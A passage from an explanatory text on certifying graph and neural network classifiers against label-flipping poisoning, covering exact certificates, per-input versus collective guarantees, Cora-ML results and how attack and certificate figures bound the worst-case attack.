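Voting gives a safe number of flips, but the true limit may be higher. *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) shows how to calculate the true limit. This is hard because each choice of flips produces a different trained model. The method works because an extremely wide network, trained in a certain way, behaves like a support vector machine, and a set of equations describes the result of training one. These equations turn the attacker's two-level problem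 into a single optimisation problem that standard software can solve. If even the worst choice of labels leaves the prediction on the same side of the boundary, the prediction is certified. If not, the solution is a set of flips that changes the prediction.

Under a per-input guarantee, the attacker may choose different label flips for each test input, as in a single-target attack, while under a collective guarantee the attacker must choose one set of flips for the whole test set, as in an availability attack. On a two-class version of Cora-ML, an attacker with a budget of 20% of the labels could change any single prediction, so the per-input method certified none for any of the networks. The same attacker could not change all the predictions at once, and the collective method certified more than 40% of them for all the networks shown.

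The training set had only ten labelled papers per class, so flipping 5% of the labels means changing one, and 20% means changing four. For a common type of graph network, the collective *certified ratio*, the share of predictions that stay the same, was 86.4% with one flip, 55.6% with two and 46.8% with three. Unlike certified accuracy, this ratio counts wrong predictions as well as right ones, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 100%.

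The guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks, but they hold with high probability for finite networks that are wide enough. The calculation also becomes extremely slow as the number of labels grows, and the current limit is graphs about the size of Cora-ML.

### Two limits on the same unknown number

Let $w$ be the share of test predictions that the worst possible attack with $r$ flips could change. An attack that somebody has carried out, and that changed a share $a$, proves that $w$ is at least $a$. A collective certificate that covers a share $c$ proves that $w$ is at most $1-c$. Together,

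$$a\le w\le 1-c .$$

If an attack changes 10% of predictions and a certificate guarantees that 40% cannot change (invented figures), the worst attack changes between 10% and 60%. A stronger attack would raise the lower limit, and a tighter certificate would reduce the upper one. With an exact certificate, the upper limit equals the share that the worst attack changes. Two flips can change 44.4% of the graph network's predictions on average, so an attack that changed only 20% would not be the best one.

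Both limits have to refer to the same model, training method, test inputs and budget. FLIP's 99.7% with 1,500 flips and the certified accuracy of 50% against 392 flips do not contradict each other, because they describe different networks with different budgets. The definitions of success may differ only if the certificate's is broader. A certificate against any change in the prediction also limits an attacker who needs one particular wrong label, because that is harder to achieve.

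The 0.2% that Dey and Islam measured on trucks is a lower limit of this kind. An attacker with 1,500 flips can succeed on at least that share of the triggered images despite the audit. Nobody has calculated a certificate for that network, so there is no proven upper limit below 100%.
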